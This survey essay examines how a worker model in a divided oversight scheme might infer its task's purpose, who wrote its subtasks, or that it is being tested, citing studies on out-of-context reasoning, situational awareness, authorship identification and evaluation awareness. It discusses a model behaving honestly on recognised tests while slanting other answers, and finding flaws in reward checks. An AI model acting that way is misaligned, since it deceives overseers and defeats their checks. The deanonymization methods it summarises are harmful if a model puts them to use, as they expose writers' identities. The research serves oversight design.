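Independence has to cover everything the worker can observe, including things nobody meant to send. When someone types a password over one common kind of encrypted connection, the computer sends each keystroke separately, so an eavesdropper who can't read the letters can still measure the time between them. Issa and colleagues cite work that used these timings to cut the number of passwords an attacker had to search by a factor of at least 250. A worker might also learn something from when its subtasks arrive or how long it gets to answer them.

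Even if the input reveals nothing, the worker may be able to guess correctly from its prior alone. Suppose nine out of ten subtasks sent to a model come from drug regulators, and the model's prior reflects this. If it guesses a regulator every time, it will be right 90% of the time with no leakage. Leakage measures only how much the input changes the worker's chance of guessing correctly, so anyone relying on the worker's ignorance should look at that chance after it has read the input.

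### Two inferences from small evidence

People have sometimes inferred a great deal from very little. In 1945 Kodak found that some of its X-ray film had fogged before anyone used it. Julian Webb, a physicist at the company, traced the fault to radioactive specks in the strawboard packaging, which came from a mill in Indiana. The radiation faded with a half-life of about a month, and Webb concluded that the source was cerium-141, a product of nuclear fission. The first atomic bomb test, in New Mexico that July, had sent the material well over a thousand miles, and the mill had drawn it in with river water.

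Spots on film could have meant a light leak, heat or old stock. Webb could rule these out because of what he already knew. Radium in packaging had spoiled Kodak's film before, so he had reason to suspect the cardboard. He also knew enough nuclear physics to see that a half-life of a month excluded radium, whose half-life is about 1,600 years. By the time he explained the fogging, the bomb was public knowledge, and a Kodak subsidiary had run a uranium plant for the bomb project. Webb could also gather more evidence by measuring the decay and comparing mills, which a worker who has only one subtask and can't ask follow-up questions cannot do.

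Georgy Flerov had even less evidence. The Soviet physicist had helped discover spontaneous fission in 1940, and in early 1942 he was serving as an air force lieutenant near Voronezh. He went to the university library there to see how foreign physicists had responded to his discovery. He found no response, and he noticed that American and British journals no longer carried papers on fission or anything by the people who used to write them. He concluded that the United States was secretly working on a bomb, and in April he told Stalin so in a letter.

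Flerov inferred secret work on fission from an absence of papers that most readers of physics journals would not have noticed. He knew how much physicists had been publishing on fission, who the leading researchers were, and that his own result deserved a reply. He also knew why a government might want to keep the subject quiet. His inference was right, but the missing papers alone did not prove it, because the war had moved many physicists to radar and other work, which would also have reduced the number of papers.

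These cases show that a small piece of evidence can be enough for someone who already knows most of the background. But they don't establish how often such inferences succeed, because people remember Webb and Flerov for being right. Nobody has counted the people who drew equally bold conclusions from spoiled film or missing papers and were wrong.

### Three frames of a falling apple

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008), part short story and part argument, is about how much more a better reasoner might infer than human experts like Webb and Flerov. In the story, stars begin to flicker in a binary pattern, one bit a second, until Earth has received about four million bits. Over the following years, scientists work out that the pattern may be a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space. More pictures arrive, ten years apart, and the scientists gradually infer much of the physics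 of the senders' universe.

Yudkowsky also claims that, in our own universe, a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have invented general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame. It might still prefer Newton's theory, but Einstein's would be "a hypothesis under direct consideration". He argues that the laws of physics are not very complicated, so a reasoner that could search through enough simple theories would find them.

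He accepts that a given amount of data limits what anyone can infer. On average, one more bit cannot rule out more than half of the remaining probability, and a bit gives no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with. But he objects that people who hear of a limit assume it must be a modest one. He compares it to the energy of a supernova, which is also limited but still far too great for a flame-retardant suit to protect anyone.

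titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that name, replied in 2023. titotal takes the claim to be that a superintelligence would think Newtonian gravity very likely after three frames, and general relativity fairly likely after one frame of an apple and one of a blade of grass. titotal grants that the first few images would rule out a great many possible worlds, and that a superintelligence might work out from them that objects exist in three dimensions and can accelerate. After that, each new frame looks much as expected and adds less and less.

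The main objection is that too many theories fit the frames. Two falling apples accelerate downwards at the same rate and do not visibly move towards each other. The gravitational pull between them is billions of times weaker than the push of a gentle breeze, so a webcam can't detect it. The frames would also fit a world where the ground pulls on everything with a constant force, or one where the camera is aboard an accelerating spaceship. To explain the fall by Newton's law, the superintelligence would have to suppose that something about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in the picture lies out of sight. To prefer general relativity, it would need a different kind of evidence, such as precise observations of Mercury's orbit.

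titotal then reveals that both of the post's example images, an apple and some grass, came from computer graphics whose code contained neither theory of gravity. If a world without general relativity can produce the same frames, the frames alone do little to show that general relativity is true.

The two arguments are partly about different things. Yudkowsky makes a good case that an extremely capable reasoner could think of the right theory early, and that a limit measured in bits may not be a practical obstacle. titotal shows that thinking of a theory is far from having grounds to believe it, and that intelligence cannot make up for observations that fit every candidate equally well. Yudkowsky's own story supports titotal's point, because the scientists still have two leading theories after years of work on the first picture, and they decide between them using the first 128 bits of the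 next one.

The comparison offers the regulator some reassurance. A capable worker can easily think of a drug-safety review as one possible purpose among thousands, but if its input fits all of them equally well, it has no more reason than before to act on that possibility. The comparison is also a warning, because both writers imagine a reasoner that must work out the laws behind the pictures for itself, while a pretrained language model has already learned physics from textbooks and would only have to recognise the apple.

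## Knowledge that training puts into the worker

An input limit restricts what the system shows a worker in a subtask, but not what a pretrained model has already learned and stores in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained fairly small language models on 550 billion tokens each, which is 5.5 billion times as much text as a 100-token subtask.

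A worker's stored knowledge shapes both the prior and the likelihood ratios it uses in Bayes' rule. Knowing what people use language models for tells it which purposes are common, which shapes the prior. It can get a likelihood ratio from the word "events" only if it has read enough trial reports to know who writes that way.

Smith's ceiling on leakage gives little protection against such a worker. Suppose the regulator allows only 100 possible inputs, so that reading one can multiply the chance of guessing the purpose by at most 100. A worker that starts with a million equally likely purposes then has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing right after reading the input. If training has already narrowed the purposes to fifty, the worker starts at 1 in 50, and under the same limit it could identify the purpose with certainty.

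*Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) uses the term "out-of-context reasoning" for cases where a language model reaches a conclusion that takes real reasoning, but the reasoning does not appear in the text in front of it. For example, a model might be asked who won the Nobel Prize for literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. If it answers correctly without writing anything down first, it must have supplied the year from stored knowledge. The reasoning may happen while the model computes its answer, or it may have happened during training. A worker in a divided task could benefit from both.

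### What a model may have read about its own situation

Pretraining text includes papers, code and social media posts about how developers train and test language models. The talks and papers that introduced factored cognition have been public since 2018, so a recent model has probably learned something about trees of workers before it receives its first subtask.

Knowing about such a scheme is different from recognising that one is part of it. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) call a model situationally aware only if it knows in technical detail how people develop models like itself, can recognise which stage of development it is in, and applies this knowledge to itself. They illustrate the last condition with an example in which Brad Pitt wakes up with amnesia. He may read in a newspaper that Brad Pitt needs daily medication, but he won't look for any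 until it occurs to him that he might be Brad Pitt. A worker could likewise explain factored cognition in detail without suspecting that the arithmetic problem in front of it comes from a tree of subtasks.

Berglund and his co-authors tested one ingredient of this ability. They trained models on descriptions of seven invented chatbots, such as "The Pangolin chatbot responds in German", without any sample conversations. Then they asked each model an English question and told it to answer as Pangolin. To pass, a model had to recall the description and act on it.

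The largest version of GPT-3 scored 2% before this training and at most 6% after training on 300 copies of one sentence about each chatbot, a difference the researchers attributed to noise. It scored 17% when trained on 300 differently worded versions of each sentence instead. In a harder test, the question mentioned only the invented company behind the chatbot. The model had to combine a document about which company made the chatbot Pangolin with another about Pangolin answering in German, and the best score was 9%.

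Those scores are low, but they come from old models and rose with model size. Evans describes recent blog posts by Ryan Greenblatt on this kind of multi-step reasoning as a notable update on past work, so the 2023 figures are a poor guide to current models. The effect of rewording probably matters more. Well-known facts appear on the web in many wordings, so pretraining resembles the condition in which GPT-3 partly succeeded. A worker is therefore more likely to draw on a widely discussed oversight method than on a procedure described once on an obscure page.

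Facts of this kind can also change how a model responds to rewards. In another experiment, a model earned up to 1 point for writing a positive film review and 10 points for answering in German. The prompt mentioned Pangolin but not German. After 500 training steps, models that had earlier learned about Pangolin answered in German 88% of the time and earned about 9.2 points on average. Models whose training had left out Pangolin never discovered the reward for German and earned less than 1 point. If developers reward workers for answers that pass a check, a worker that has learned how the check works might find a flaw in it just as quickly.

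A worker usually has to reason in the opposite direction, from an example to its source. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports a test of this on GPT-4o, a much stronger model. After training on descriptions of invented chatbots, GPT-4o could name at least one of them from samples of its replies. A worker that has learned how a certain agency words its requests might identify the agency from a request in the same way. This would probably be harder, because the researchers trained GPT-4o specifically on the descriptions it needed, whereas the agency's style may appear in only a few documents among billions.

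Laine and colleagues built a much broader test in 2024, the Situational Awareness Dataset. It has over 13,000 questions in seven categories and tests models through question answering and instruction following, according to the survey *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025). The survey defines situational awareness as knowing facts about oneself, making inferences about one's situation and acting on this knowledge. The dataset's original scores are for models that developers have since replaced. Another survey, *AI Awareness* (2025), concluded that language models were showing "increasingly refined situational awareness", including the ability to tell training, evaluation and deployment apart.

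Such tests measure what a worker knows about itself and its overseers. A model could do well on them and still be unable to identify which drug or regulator the question about groups A and B concerns.

### How training can pool the pieces

Giving every subtask to a fresh copy of the worker stops the copies from comparing what they have seen. But if the system also trains its workers on subtasks, as iterated amplification does, each subtask can leave information in the weights that all later copies share. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, notes that the agents in a related scheme may also share parameters or be copies of one agent. One subtask might give the numbers of heart attacks, another the drug's sales, and a third the alternatives for its patients. Each worker sees only one of these, but a copy trained on all three might connect them.

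Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether a model can combine scattered evidence like this. They replaced the names of five cities (Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos) with codes such as "City 50337". Then they trained GPT-3.5 on 25,225 short examples, each giving the distance or direction between a coded city and a named city at least 2,000 km away. One example might put City 50337 at 16,900 km from Sydney. They also changed each distance at random by up to 200 km, so that the model could not match it to a memorised figure.

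A single distance places the hidden city somewhere on a circle around a known city. A second circle usually crosses the first at two points, and a third can show which of the two is right. The model therefore had to combine several examples with knowledge of world geography, which had to come from pretraining.

After this training, the researchers asked the model which city the code stood for. They put no distances in the prompt and did not let the model reason in writing. GPT-3.5 named the right city 56% of the time on average. It also assigned a 57% probability to the correct local dish when the wrong options came from neighbouring countries, although none of the training examples had mentioned food. GPT-4 did better.

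GPT-3.5 did worse when it was given the examples in its prompt than when it was trained on them. With up to 200 examples in the prompt, it answered questions about the coded cities no better than the baseline. The comparison is uneven, because training used about 5,000 examples per city and the researchers did not let the model reason in writing about the examples in its prompt. Even so, training let the model combine facts that it could not combine when they were all in its prompt.

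The models also learned patterns from training that no single example could show. In another task, each example recorded a single toss of a coin, and the question was whether the coin landed on heads 70% or 80% of the time. It takes at least 122 tosses to tell these apart with 90% confidence. All the models favoured the 80% answer, but those trained on the 80% coin favoured it more strongly. In 22 of 24 cases, the researchers could tell from the strength of this preference which coin a GPT-3.5 model had trained on. If a regulator trained a worker on the results of its checks, the worker might similarly learn how often the checkers reject a certain kind of answer, even if no subtask mentions it.

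Prior knowledge sometimes caused the model to answer incorrectly. When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 answered Istanbul, even after training on distances to nearby cities in Turkey. Its prior toward the better-known city outweighed the evidence. For the same reason, a worker might mistake a little-known drug for a famous one.

The codes probably helped the model to connect the evidence. "City 50337" linked the relevant examples, and an instruction explained that a company had given real cities code numbers. Another test had no such label, and each example came from one of two hidden arithmetic rules. GPT-3.5 learned to produce the right outputs almost perfectly, but it was only slightly able to pick out the two rules from a list of options, performing poorly but above the baseline. Putting the same case number on every subtask would therefore make it easier for a model to pool evidence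 from them.

In 2024, Treutlein and colleagues thought the models of the time were unlikely to show this ability in situations that matter for safety, which would require much more complex reasoning. Later experiments found that models could learn things about themselves that their training examples never stated. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes work in which models trained to choose risky options could, in some circumstances, report that they were risky. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) cites an experiment in which a model trained to give 19th-century names for birds began to act in general as if it were from the 19th century. Training on thousands of subtasks in one regulator's style might likewise affect what a worker assumes about its whole situation.

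The conclusions a model draws from pooled facts may be wrong. In *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues showed models facts such as a < b and b < c only during training. The models' success at deriving further facts, such as a < c, varied with the complexity of the task. *Generalization or Hallucination?* (2025) studied five leading models and traced both sound and false conclusions to the same tendency to link concepts, which produced sound conclusions only when the concepts were causally related. A worker may therefore be wrong about what its subtasks are for. Even then, the system loses the protection that the worker's ignorance gave it, because the worker can slant its answers to suit a wrong guess.

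None of these experiments trained a model on the pieces of a real divided task and then asked it what the task was for. Real subtasks would be mixed with unrelated material, and the purpose of a drug review is more complicated than the name of a city. A system that never trains on its own subtasks avoids this pooling, unless records of its work end up in a later model's training data.

### Leaving topics out of the training data

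Developers could instead limit what the worker knows, as Drexler proposed with his compact learner. Kumar and Garrabrant (2019), in *Thoughts on Human Models*, called for more work on AI systems without "human models", meaning models of what people want, approve of or do.

One of their reasons is that people can check a system's work more reliably when the system knows little about them. Suppose an AI system designs a city's transit network and people examine the result. If the system knows a lot about transit and little about people, a design that looks good probably is good. If it also has a detailed model of what people approve of, the design may look good only because it suits the people judging it. In a divided task, a worker that knows nothing about how people check answers would find it hard to write answers that merely please the checkers.

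Kumar and Garrabrant accept that such systems would be harder to use, because somebody would have to turn each useful task into a precise problem that doesn't depend on knowledge of people. They also doubt that the separation could be complete, because almost any task contains some information about the people who set it and what they wanted, as a puzzle does about its designer. A model that started out ignorant of people could therefore learn something about them from its work.

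Hubinger describes a stricter version called STEM AI. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and would use tools for inspecting its internals to check that it reasons about nothing else. Such a model might still do valuable work on problems like protein folding, but it could not help with research on aligning AI with people, because its safety would depend on never reasoning about people. It could compare the event rates in groups A and B for the regulator, but would be little use for reading doctors' reports or judging which treatment patients would turn to instead.

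O'Brien and colleagues tested the effect of removing a topic from ordinary pretraining text. They removed biology that could be relevant to biological weapons but did not try to remove knowledge about AI systems, tests or overseers, so their results apply to situational knowledge only by analogy.

They listed suspect terms and removed every pretraining document that contained at least two of them, 8.42% of the total. They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the rest. In a milder version, a second model returned harmless documents to the data for the last phase of training, which reduced the share removed in that phase from 9.36% to 4.96%. This two-step filtering added less than 1% to the training computation.

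The filtered models scored at about chance on the removed topics when they had to assess each possible answer separately. They did somewhat better on multiple-choice questions, perhaps because they had learned general tricks for answering them. Their scores on unrelated subjects showed no decline. The models still lacked most of the removed knowledge after further training on about 300 million tokens of the missing material. Far less training was enough to undo earlier methods that suppress knowledge after a model has learned it.

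Treutlein and colleagues had suggested that a model might reconstruct a censored fact from hints in the remaining documents. The chance-level scores suggest that these models reconstructed very little. But O'Brien and his co-authors had deliberately erred toward removing too much, and their models were small. A larger model, or one trained on less thoroughly filtered data, might have recovered more.

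The filtered models could easily be given the missing facts in the prompt. The researchers had a language model write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Similarly, a subtask that explains who is asking and why would give a filtered worker much of what the filter had removed. Filtering therefore works best with an input limit that keeps such background out of the subtask.

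A technique called circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of a chosen topic, made it harder for the models to use the abstracts. But none of the defences worked when the researchers combined further training on the topic with an abstract in the prompt.

They also tried adding false biology to the training text, but this had no convincing advantage over filtering alone. Overseers might also fail to mislead workers with false accounts of their tests, because models can learn which sources are reliable. Berglund and colleagues trained GPT-3 on conflicting descriptions of chatbots from two invented news outlets, one of which was right 75% of the time. For chatbots about which it had seen no other evidence, the model followed the more reliable outlet in 92% of cases.

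Filtering has to happen before pretraining, so a regulator that rents a finished model depends on the developer to do it. Situational knowledge would probably be harder to remove than dangerous biology, which can be filtered with a list of technical terms. Facts about regulators, companies and courts appear in ordinary news stories, and workers need many of them to do their jobs. Writing about AI oversight is a more practical target because it is rarer, has its own vocabulary and isn't needed for most subtasks. A worker trained without it might know nothing about trees of workers or how people check them, but could still recognise a drug trial.

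## Working out who is asking from a short text

A worker that could tell who wrote its subtask would learn something about its overseers, and might guess the purpose from that. In 2026, several people tested how well language models can name an author from a short text. Their results cover two abilities, recognition and matching.

Recognition relies on what a model learned in pretraining. If the training text included a lot of somebody's writing, the model may be able to identify that person as the author of a new text from the text alone. In matching, a program compares an anonymous text with a stored collection of texts by known authors and picks the author of the most similar one. A worker that sees one subtask and remembers no others can recognise an author, but it can't match texts unless somebody gives it a collection to search.

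### Naming a writer from memory

In *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, the journalist Kelsey Piper describes testing new models by pasting in an unpublished draft and asking who wrote it. In April 2026, she gave Anthropic's then-new model, Claude Opus 4.7, 125 words about a foreign political television series, and it named her as the most likely author. ChatGPT guessed the columnist Matthew Yglesias, and Gemini guessed the blogger Scott Alexander. Claude also named Piper in a private mode without stored memory, on a friend's computer, and through the developer interface, so her account details probably didn't give her away.

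Piper accepts that this passage was fairly easy, because she has published a great deal and the text is plainly the start of a political column, which leaves few candidates. But Claude also identified her from a pupil's progress report, a film review and a college application essay she wrote 15 years earlier. It needed about 500 words to identify her from a fantasy novel. ChatGPT also identified her from the film review and the essay.

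Megan McArdle, a Washington Post columnist, gave Opus 4.7 shorter and shorter passages of her unpublished writing to find out how much it needed to identify her. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI end anonymity?* quotes her as finding that it needed 1,441 words of a romance novel she began almost 20 years ago, 1,132 words of a more recent science fiction novel, and as few as 124 words of a eulogy for her mother. She had removed some biographical details from the eulogy, but a eulogy is still likely to contain more clues about its author than a novel.

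All these passages are far longer than the 22-word question about groups A and B. At that length, the upper limit on how much a text can leak is far too high to prevent a reader from identifying one person among billions.

Less famous writers repeated the test. Stevens (2026), in *Claude knows who you are*, calls himself one of the most minor internet personalities, but he reports that Opus 4.7 reliably named him. When he asked it directly about himself, it answered that it had no information about him. Asking a worker whether it can identify its overseers is therefore a poor way to find out.

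In *A case study on truesight capabilities of Claude Opus 4.7*, Järviniemi, a Finnish researcher who has written about deception by language models, tested whether the model could identify him from his writing. He showed it two short chat messages, translated from Finnish, one of which mentioned asking Claude to pick an author from a list of about 20 Finns. In 30 attempts, the model named him 12 times, gave his surname with the wrong first name once, and named Kaj Sotala, another Finnish writer, 17 times. It named him consistently when given a 500-word English text about programming a game-playing bot, even after he cut the paragraph that identified the game.

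The model seems to have used more than the topic to recognise him from another of his texts, on the philosophy of science. He shortened the text from the end until the model stopped recognising him. Correct answers fell from 6 out of 12 to none when he removed one sentence, about his anxiety that other people would dismiss something.

### Fame, selective reporting and wrong names

These reports could easily give too strong an impression, because people whom Claude names are probably more likely to write about it than people it fails to name. Some people who tried Stevens's prompt got the wrong name or a refusal. Even for Stevens, a prompt that had worked at least 90% of the time worked only about 15% of the time the next day.

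Many of the testers also belong to a small group of people who write online about AI and rationality, so a model that guesses from this group will sometimes be right without recognising anyone's style. Järviniemi tried a single bland sentence about a topic from a discussion with his mother. When the model gave a name at all, it most often named Scott Alexander, so its prior evidently favoured a few well-known writers.

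Account settings can mislead in the same way. When one of Piper's readers asked Claude who wrote her text, it first named several other writers. The reader then noticed that most of them were on a list in his saved preferences. After he deleted the list, Claude repeatedly named Piper.

Piper also tested passages by friends who publish little under their own names, and Claude could not identify the writers. But it attributed one friend's messages in a private chat channel to two other members, both close friends of the writer. Even a wrong answer like this reveals the writer's social circle. Similarly, a worker that attributed a drug regulator's question to the wrong statistician there would still have identified the agency.

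The next version, Claude Opus 4.8, seemed to have lost the ability. It refused much more often, and when it did guess, it never named Stevens from prompts similar to those that had worked. Some people suspected that Anthropic had trained the model to hide the ability, and others thought the model had become worse at several tasks. The refusals alone don't show which explanation is right, because a model can recognise an author and still decline to name them.

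*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study from later in the year, avoided most of these problems. It gave models one text at a time and asked who wrote it, with no web access, list of candidates or writing samples. The largest set was 15,136 peer reviews by 3,342 people for ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. Neither the reviews nor their writers' names had ever been published. One of the researchers, who had been a programme chair of the conference, ran this part himself so that the others never saw the reviews.

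Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of the reviews, Claude Opus 5.5 for 49%, and the weakest model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for 5%. The researchers counted every review, so selective reporting can't explain these figures. The Claude models refused fewer than 2% of all the texts in the study, so what happened with Opus 4.8 did not last.

However, fame matters a great deal. Desai and colleagues measured a Reddit user's fame by how much they had posted in the same community over the past year, and a fiction writer's by how many ratings their books had on Goodreads. The table shows the share of texts whose writer Fable 5.2 named correctly.

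| Writer | Correctly named |
|---|---|
| Reddit user with no recent posts in the community | 2% |
| Reddit user with 1 to 50 posts | 13% |
| Reddit user with more than 500 posts | 69% |
| Fiction writer with no Goodreads profile | 4% |
| Fiction writer with 1,000 to 10,000 ratings | 50% |
| Fiction writer with more than 10,000 ratings | 100% |

The models could partly predict whose writing they would identify. The researchers gave each model only a person's name and asked it to rate the name's familiarity from 0 to 3. Fable 5.2 identified none of the reviews by people it rated 0 and 76% of those by people it rated 3. More time to reason helped most with people it rated slightly familiar. Its accuracy on Reddit users in that group rose from about 8% at the lowest effort to around 40% at the highest. A regulator could use such ratings to check which of its staff a worker is likely to recognise,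 though an untrustworthy worker might give false ratings.

Wrong guesses protect an author's anonymity less than the early reports suggested. On the public texts, when Fable 5.2 was at least 25% confident in its answer, it was right 87% of the time. Only 0.3% of its answers were wrong names given with at least 80% confidence. A worker that acted only when it was confident would rarely be mistaken about the author, much like Smith's observer who guesses only after seeing the secret.

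Fable 5.2 also did better with longer stories, naming the writer of 14% of those under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000, although each group had only about 30 stories. The study did not examine a request as short as the regulator's question.

Naming an author doesn't always depend on style. In public journal reviews, Fable 5.2 named 80% of the reviewers who cited their own work but only 17% of the others. To measure the effect of topic, the researchers took 34 new papers on language processing, gave Opus 5.5 five keywords for each, and asked it for two researchers who work on the problem. One of the two was an author of the paper in 12% of cases. With the title and abstract, the figure was 53%. When the model saw the full text and had to name an author, it succeeded for 76% of the papers. This last step changed both the question and the amount of text, so the increase can't all be attributed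 to style, but the topic alone was clearly not enough.

### Personal traits

A worker that can't name the writer may still infer where they come from or what they do for a living. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) credit Staab and colleagues with showing in 2023 that language models can infer location, occupation and income from people's online writing with high accuracy. They think the models used the same clues as a skilled human investigator and mainly made the work cheaper.

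A more recent claim is that Claude Opus 4.6 identified a native Russian speaker from six ordinary English words. The claim comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, which covers tests before its release. Early versions sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one example, the model replied in Russian to a despairing message that began "Mom is sleeping in the next room" and later mentioned vodka.

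Anthropic's researchers examined the model's internal activity as it read the message. They used a second model trained to describe this activity in words, and a separate method for finding internal patterns linked to particular concepts. Both methods showed signs of Russian by the sixth word, "next", well before the mention of vodka. The model made the same kind of early assumption in four other conversations, where it switched to Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish.

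The popular version of the story goes further than this evidence. Anthropic reports that the model assumed the writer was Russian, but does not confirm that the writer was Russian. The researchers also chose five conversations in which the model had switched languages, so their sample can't show how often the model makes such an assumption or how often it is right.

The Russian example still matters for divided tasks because it shows that a model can form an assumption about the writer while doing something else. Nobody had asked it where the writer came from. In nearly all the tests of authorship, the prompt asked for a name, but a worker comparing groups A and B has no such instruction and might never consider who wrote the question. In a similar anecdote about Opus 4.7, a Finnish writer gave the model three paragraphs and asked only for the author's native language, and it named him as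 the author.

### Matching texts against a stored history

Some companies offer to pass people's requests to a language model without revealing who sent them. They remove account details and internet addresses, but the model's provider still sees the text. In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity from LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) tested whether a provider could identify who wrote these requests by comparing them with its registered users' earlier conversations.

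They used only the users' side of real conversations from two public datasets. WildChat contains general conversations with OpenAI's models, and SWE-Chat contains programmers' conversations with coding assistants. After cleaning, the data included about 175,000 conversations from more than 25,000 people. The texts were short, with a median of 45 words per conversation in WildChat and 58 in SWE-Chat. The researchers also removed file paths, web addresses, usernames and project names from the programmers' texts.

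They treated the most recent quarter of each dataset as anonymous and the earlier conversations as the provider's records. An embedding model turned each conversation into a list of 3,072 numbers, chosen so that similar texts get similar lists. In the simplest attack, the program found the earlier conversation closest to the anonymous one and guessed that both had the same author. If no earlier conversation was close enough, it classified the writer as absent from the records.

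The attacks correctly linked 50–75% of the coding users in the records, and up to about 10% of the general users, to at least one of their anonymous conversations. Random guessing linked at most 5% of the coding users and 1% of the general users. For the attacks, the false acceptance rate, which is the share of people with no records whom the program wrongly linked to somebody at least once, was held to 10%.

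The coding result is based on only about 30 people, so it amounts to between 15 and 23 of them. The general result is based on roughly 500 to 1,500. Neither result is the chance of linking a particular conversation. If each of a person's ten conversations had an independent 10% chance of being linked correctly, that person would have a 65% chance of at least one correct link. Programmers probably also return to the same project repeatedly, which would make their conversations easier to match regardless of their style.

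A false acceptance rate of 10% is high for anyone who wants to act on the links. If 1,000 anonymous users are in the records and 1,000 are not, linking 10% of the first group correctly and 10% of the second group wrongly would produce 100 true links and 100 false ones. Older records also worked less well, and adding more of them did not reliably help, because it added more people who could be mistaken for the right one.

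The program could also group anonymous conversations by author without naming anyone. Its groupings scored about 0.45–0.6 for coding users and 0.4–0.5 for general users on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.1–0.3 for simple baselines. In a divided task, this could show which subtasks came from the same person even if that person had never used the system before.

Rewriting the messages barely reduced the share of people the program linked to their records. Pham and colleagues tried one tool that pushes every text towards the same formal style and another that replaces identifying details and removes habits such as emoji and unusual capitals. They also added text designed to mislead the embedding model about the topic. This made grouping noticeably harder but had no meaningful effect on linking. One likely reason is that one recognisable conversation is enough to link somebody, so a defence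 has to work on every conversation. The researchers conclude that defences need to change the content as well as the style.

Lermen and colleagues had already shown that a model can identify many people when it has much more text. They started with 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. A model summarised each user's posts, and the researchers removed names and other direct identifiers. A second model then searched the web for each person. It correctly identified 226 users (67%) and named the wrong person 25 times, at a cost of $1 to $4 per profile.

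They also tested matching without a web search, using 987 LinkedIn profiles and about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. A language model summarised what each account revealed about its owner, and an embedding search found the 100 accounts most similar to each profile. One model chose the best candidate, and a stronger model checked the choice and gave a confidence score. With the confidence threshold set so that 99% of the proposed matches were right, the system found 45% of the accounts. The embedding search alone found 4.4%, and an older method based on fixed attributes such as cities and employers found 0.1%.

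These people had chosen to link their accounts in public, so they were probably easier to find than somebody trying to hide. They had also written far more than a subtask contains, and the amount of text matters. The researchers also matched Reddit users by the films they discussed. At a threshold where 90% of the matches were right, the system found 3% of users who had mentioned only one film in both sets of posts, and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

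A fresh copy of a worker has no such records, but matching becomes a danger if the worker can search the web, keeps notes from earlier subtasks or has access to logs. Training on subtasks could also teach the worker to recognise people who were not famous enough to appear much in pretraining. The company that supplies the worker may hold years of the regulator's requests, which threatens the regulator's privacy but gives the worker no knowledge.

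### Whose style a subtask carries

Piper, McArdle, Stevens and Järviniemi all tested text written by people. So did Pham and colleagues, except when they tested rewriting defences, while Lermen and colleagues mostly used models' summaries of human posts. A subtask typed by a member of the regulator's staff resembles these texts and reflects that person's style and interests. In a tree of language models, however, people may write only the question at the top, and another model writes the subtask for the worker that compares groups A and B.

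Desai and colleagues also tested text written by models, using stories, news articles and opinion pieces from 34 models made by 11 companies. Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon each identified the company about 98% of the time or more when the text came from an Anthropic, OpenAI or Google model. The three models did much worse with the other eight companies, and attributed nearly all the texts by Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to Claude. They could rarely name the exact version.

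Text written by a model reveals little about the person who used the model. A commercial detector marked 770 of the study's 1,559 public peer reviews as AI-generated, and the models identified the reviewer for only 1–4% of these. Opus 5.5 identified the reviewer for 28% of the remaining reviews. When another model reworded private reviews that people had written, accuracy fell from about 41% to about 15%, so some clues to the author survived the rewording.

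Having a model write the subtasks may therefore hide the regulator's staff, but it gives the worker a different clue. Leading models can reliably tell human from AI writing, at least in documents that average about 750 words. Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human-written texts. A worker that recognises a model's phrasing can infer that it is probably part of an automated system, and may suspect that a copy of itself wrote the question. None of the studies tested this on a one-line subtask.

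The author of a subtask may not be the person who checks the answer, so identifying one does not identify the other. The two are most closely linked when somebody writes a test by hand. People who design tests for language models often publish papers and forum posts about those tests, which makes their writing easier to recognise and their identity more informative. A worker that identified Järviniemi as the author of its question would have good reason to suspect an experiment.

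## Working out whether a task is a test and what is at stake

A worker may suspect that it is in an experiment without recognising who wrote the question. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that somebody is testing it rather than using it. Researchers have measured it more thoroughly than any other guess models make about the purpose of their input. It matters a great deal to overseers because a worker that recognises tests could answer them honestly and slant its other answers. Limiting the input does little to prevent this, because a single bit can be enough.

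### How well models recognise a test

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) was the first systematic measurement of how well models can tell tests from real use, according to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026). Nine leading models classified 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources as tests or real use. The usual measure of success is AUROC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen test higher than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The best model reached 0.83 overall and 0.95 on "agentic" transcripts, in which a model works through many steps with tools.

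Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with newer models and material. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, mainly chats and coding sessions. Twelve models judged the transcripts by answering up to five questions about each, such as whether the exchange came from a test suite or who benefited from it. A judge's score for a transcript was the share of its answers that pointed to a test. The questions came from a pool of 20, four of them taken from Needham and colleagues. The researchers used a sample of the transcripts to choose the most effective set for each judge, because questions that worked well for one model sometimes did little better than chance with another.

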